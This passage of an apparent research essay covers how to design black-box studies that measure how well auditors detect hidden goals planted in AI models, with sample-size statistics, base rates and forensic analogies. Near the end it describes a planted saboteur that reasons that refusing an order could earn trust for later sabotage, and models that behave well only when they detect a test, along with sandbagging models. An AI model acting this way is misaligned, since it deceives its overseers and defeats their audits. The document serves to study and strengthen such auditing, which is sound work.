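The organisers must fix the number of models, the cut-offs and the main analysis before the first audit. PCAST rejected the Miami-Dade researchers' lower error rate because they had reclassified errors as clerical after seeing the answers. Organisers of an audit study may be similarly tempted to remove a false alarm when an auditor flags a clean model for a real fault that nobody planted. If the study tests for sabotage and an auditor reports sabotage in a clean model, the result should remain a false alarm unless the organisers can demonstrate sabotage by a test they chose beforehand. They can record other faults separately.

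An outside body with no stake in the result should choose the models, keep the list of planted ones and score the answers. It will still need the developer's cooperation, because outside testers do not always have the access needed to train a model, according to the UK's AI Security Institute. The developer's staff who train the models will know the answers, so they must have no contact with the auditors. Taylor and colleagues ran a practice game partly to find such leaks.

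Open data creates a problem that forensic researchers hardly face. Once the organisers publish the planted models, human auditors know the correct answers, and future AI auditors may learn them in training. The organisers could immediately publish every team's answers and two-thirds of the models, and keep the remaining third sealed for the next round. Outsiders could then recalculate the error rates right away and examine the sealed models later.

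### How many models are enough

The confidence bound for a run of correct answers also applies to audits. If auditors find the planted goal in 10 of 10 models, the result shows only that sensitivity is probably above 74 percent.

The same calculation applies to clean models. With no false alarms, it takes 59 independent clean models to bring the upper confidence bound on the false positive rate below 5 percent, and 299 to bring it below 1 percent. Small samples also make the usual margin of error misleading. With 10 successes in 10 attempts, the textbook formula based on the bell curve gives a margin of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using such formulas with fewer than a few hundred data points. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, on which they rely.)

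Planning for no false alarms would be risky, because auditors who wrongly flag only 1 clean model in 100 still have a 45 percent chance of at least one false alarm in 59 clean models. The organisers can allow for a few false alarms by starting with more models, but they must not add models after seeing a false alarm.

| False alarms allowed | Independent clean models needed for a bound below 5 percent | Chance of success if the true rate is 1 percent |
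|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

These numbers assume that every answer is independent, but answers from the same team are not. An overly suspicious team will probably raise false alarms on several of its clean models. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of answers per auditor and r is the correlation between two answers from the same auditor. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. Every answer counts in full when r is 0, while all of an auditor's answers together count as one when r is 1. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a paper on the statistics of testing language models, cites work on when to correct for this kind of clustering.

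Suppose 20 auditors each give 30 answers about clean models, and r, the correlation between answers from the same auditor, is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, so the 600 answers are equivalent to about 154 independent ones. If there are no false alarms, the upper confidence bound is 1.9 percent, compared with 0.5 percent for 600 independent answers. Collecting more answers from the same 20 auditors adds little, because the total can never be equivalent to more than 20/0.1 = 200 independent answers. Collecting the same 600 answers from 60 auditors, ten from each, would be equivalent to about 316.

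A correlation of 0.1 may be too low. In the first Ames firearms study, five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false matches, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.3. If a study finds no false alarms, the organisers cannot estimate the correlation from its data, so they have to assume a value in advance.

Answers about the same model are correlated too. If 20 teams audited the same 30 clean models, they would again give 600 answers, but those answers would cover only 30 models. Suppose one clean model in 20 has some harmless feature that would fool almost every auditor. A set of 30 would have a 21 percent chance (0.95^30) of including no such model, and all 20 teams could then make no errors. In AuditBench, if the 16 attempts on each model have a correlation of 0.5, the 896 attempts with each tool carry about as much information as 105 independent attempts.

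This is why the proposed study uses 240 different models and gives each model to only one team in each group. Each team sees six clean models on average, so at r = 0.1 the 120 clean models count as 80 independent ones. With no false alarms, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 3.7 percent. If the teams find the goal in 96 of the 120 planted models, or 80 percent, the lower bound on sensitivity is about 71 percent. Eighty planted models in each group are roughly enough to detect a rise in sensitivity from 60 to 80 percent when auditors have interpretability tools.

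The models may also resemble one another because they share an ancestor. If the researchers build the 120 clean models from six original models, and clean models with the same ancestor have a further correlation of 0.05, the 120 provide about as much information as 49 independent models. The upper bound on the false positive rate rises to about 6 percent. Adding more original models would help more than adding more versions of the same six.

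### What an alarm or a clean result means

Suppose 5 percent of models have the goal, the audit's sensitivity is 0.80, its false positive rate is 0.05, and there are no inconclusive answers. Of 10,000 models, 500 have the goal, and the auditors catch 400 of them. They also raise false alarms on 475 of the 9,500 models without the goal. Of the 875 alarms, 400 are correct, or about 46 percent. The auditors clear 9,125 models, of which 100 have the goal, so a cleared model has about a 1 percent chance of having it.

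Both results depend heavily on how common the goal is.

| Share of models with the goal | Chance that an alarm is right | Chance that a cleared model has the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 5% | 46% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 94% | 17% |

Nobody knows what share of new AI models have the problem an audit looks for, and an error-rate study cannot estimate it because the researchers decide how many models with the problem to include. A developer who reports a clean result should therefore publish the audit's sensitivity and false positive rate, so that readers who assume different shares can calculate how likely the model is to have the problem.

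PCAST advises being suspicious of any test with very low sensitivity, because its false positives may match or outnumber its rare correct detections. In AuditBench, tools averaged a 22 percent success rate on the hardest group of models. Suppose an audit had that sensitivity and a false positive rate of 5 percent. If 5 percent of models had the goal, only 19 percent of alarms would be correct. A clean result would lower the chance that a model had the goal only from 5 percent to 4.1 percent.

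### Where the comparison with forensics breaks down

In a criminal trial, a false match can send an innocent person to prison, so forensic researchers worry most about false positives. A false alarm about an AI model usually takes up investigators' time or delays a release. Missing a model's hidden goal could do much more harm, so a safety study needs at least as many models with planted goals as clean ones. To show with 95 percent confidence that sensitivity is above 95 percent, auditors would have to catch 59 out of 59 independent models with planted goals.

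The best cut-off for an alarm also changes. Suppose a lower cut-off raises sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.95 and the false positive rate from 0.05 to 0.30. Among the same 10,000 models, the auditors would miss 25 goals instead of 100 and raise 2,850 false alarms instead of 475. The lower cut-off is better if a missed goal is more than about 32 times as bad as a false alarm. Because the teams report probabilities, the organisers can calculate the error rates at every cut-off, and a developer can choose one for its next audit.

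A second difference is that planted goals may not resemble natural ones. Researchers can fire test bullets from an ordinary pistol, but they can't produce a naturally scheming model on request. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training may leave traces that make planted behaviour easier to find. But the AI Security Institute points out that a truly deceptive model would probably have to reason about when to underperform, which might make it easier to catch than the models in the sandbagging game. An audit's measured sensitivity could therefore be higher or lower than its sensitivity to natural goals.

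AI models and auditing tools also change much faster than fingerprints or guns. The FBI's first fingerprint study was still useful when the second appeared 14 years later. Anthropic published system cards for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, so a study that took a year would describe models and tools that had already been replaced.

One answer is to test continuously. The developer could give an outside body ten planted and ten clean versions of each new model. A perfect score on one batch would only put sensitivity above 74 percent and the false positive rate below 26 percent. After six batches, with 60 models of each kind, those bounds would be 95 percent and 5 percent if every answer were correct and independent. Pooling the batches works only if auditors perform about equally well on successive models, so the organisers would have to watch for a decline.

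Finally, an AI model, unlike a fingerprint, may recognise that it is being examined and behave well until the audit is over. One of the planted saboteurs trained by Treutlein and colleagues received an improper order to release another model outside the company. In its written reasoning, it considered whether the order was a test and noted that refusing might earn it trust that it could use for sabotage later. It then refused, which would have looked like good conduct to an auditor who read only the refusal.

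That saboteur wrote down its reasoning, but others might not. The study should therefore include planted models trained to behave well whenever they detect signs of a test, which Treutlein and colleagues left to future work. Interpretability may have its greatest advantage with these models, since a goal could leave traces in a model's activations even when the model behaves perfectly. Comparing the two groups of teams would show whether interpretability has that advantage.

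Ideally, the auditors should not know they are being tested. A developer could occasionally slip a planted model into its normal audit queue, much as the Houston laboratory hides fake cases among real ones. A separate group would have to keep track of the planted models and make sure nobody released one.

### Do audits need black-box studies?

A probe with a fixed threshold is close to an objective method, which PCAST would let researchers validate step by step without a black-box study. The probe always gives the same answer for the same activations, so results don't vary between examiners. A developer could also run it on thousands of models without paying human auditors.

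This makes validation easier, but researchers can test whether a high score indicates a hidden goal only on models whose goals they already know. That inference is uncertain, while recording activations and computing the score are easy. AI auditors have no equivalent of the genetic databases that DNA analysts use to calculate the chance of a coincidental match.

AuditBench showed that researchers still have to test the whole audit when people or agents interpret a tool's output. Agents given summaries from Petri, an automated behavioural tester, questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them. The agents with summaries found the planted behaviour in 30.9 percent of attempts, compared with 35.5 percent for agents that could only chat with the model.

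A more serious objection is that AI auditors can run experiments that forensic examiners cannot. They can change one detail of a prompt, retrain the model, or steer it by adding a chosen pattern to its activations as it writes. If removing an internal feature reliably stops a model from sabotaging code, that is direct evidence about that model, whatever the average error rate of auditors. Auditors also don't need an error rate to confirm that a model deleted a safety check if the deletion is in the log.

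Well-documented alarms may therefore need less support from a black-box study than a fingerprint match does. But experiments can mislead too. In AuditBench, steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they did not have. In the sandbagging game, training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved clean models as well, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. Steering can also show that a pattern of activations can cause a behaviour without showing that the model normally uses that pattern.

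Experiments help much less when auditors find nothing, because an experiment can only test for a goal that the auditors already suspect. Measuring how many goals they never suspect requires having auditors examine models with deliberately planted goals. The case for a black-box study is therefore strongest when a developer wants to cite an audit that found nothing as evidence of safety.

The Department of Justice rejected PCAST's claim that only black-box studies can validate a subjective method, and some of the department's reasoning applies to audits. Natural examples of hidden goals are scarce, so developers will have to combine audits with other evidence, such as records of how models behave in use. Smith and colleagues think a fairly good detector could help researchers gather more evidence over time. But they argue that a developer needs evidence of a detector's accuracy before taking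 costly steps in response to its results, such as pausing a release. A black-box study of models with planted goals would provide some of that evidence, though it could not show how well the audit detects hidden goals that arise naturally.

Audits used only to find leads can meet a lower standard, as PCAST allows for police investigations. An AI auditor may follow up a strange feature without knowing how often such features are misleading, because other evidence can confirm or refute the lead. Suppose a tool flags 60 percent of models with a hidden goal and 20 percent of clean ones. If 5 percent of models have a hidden goal, about 14 percent of the models it flags will have one, which may be enough to decide where to look next. If the tool doesn't flag a model, the chance that the model has a hidden goal falls only from 5 percent to 2.6 percent.
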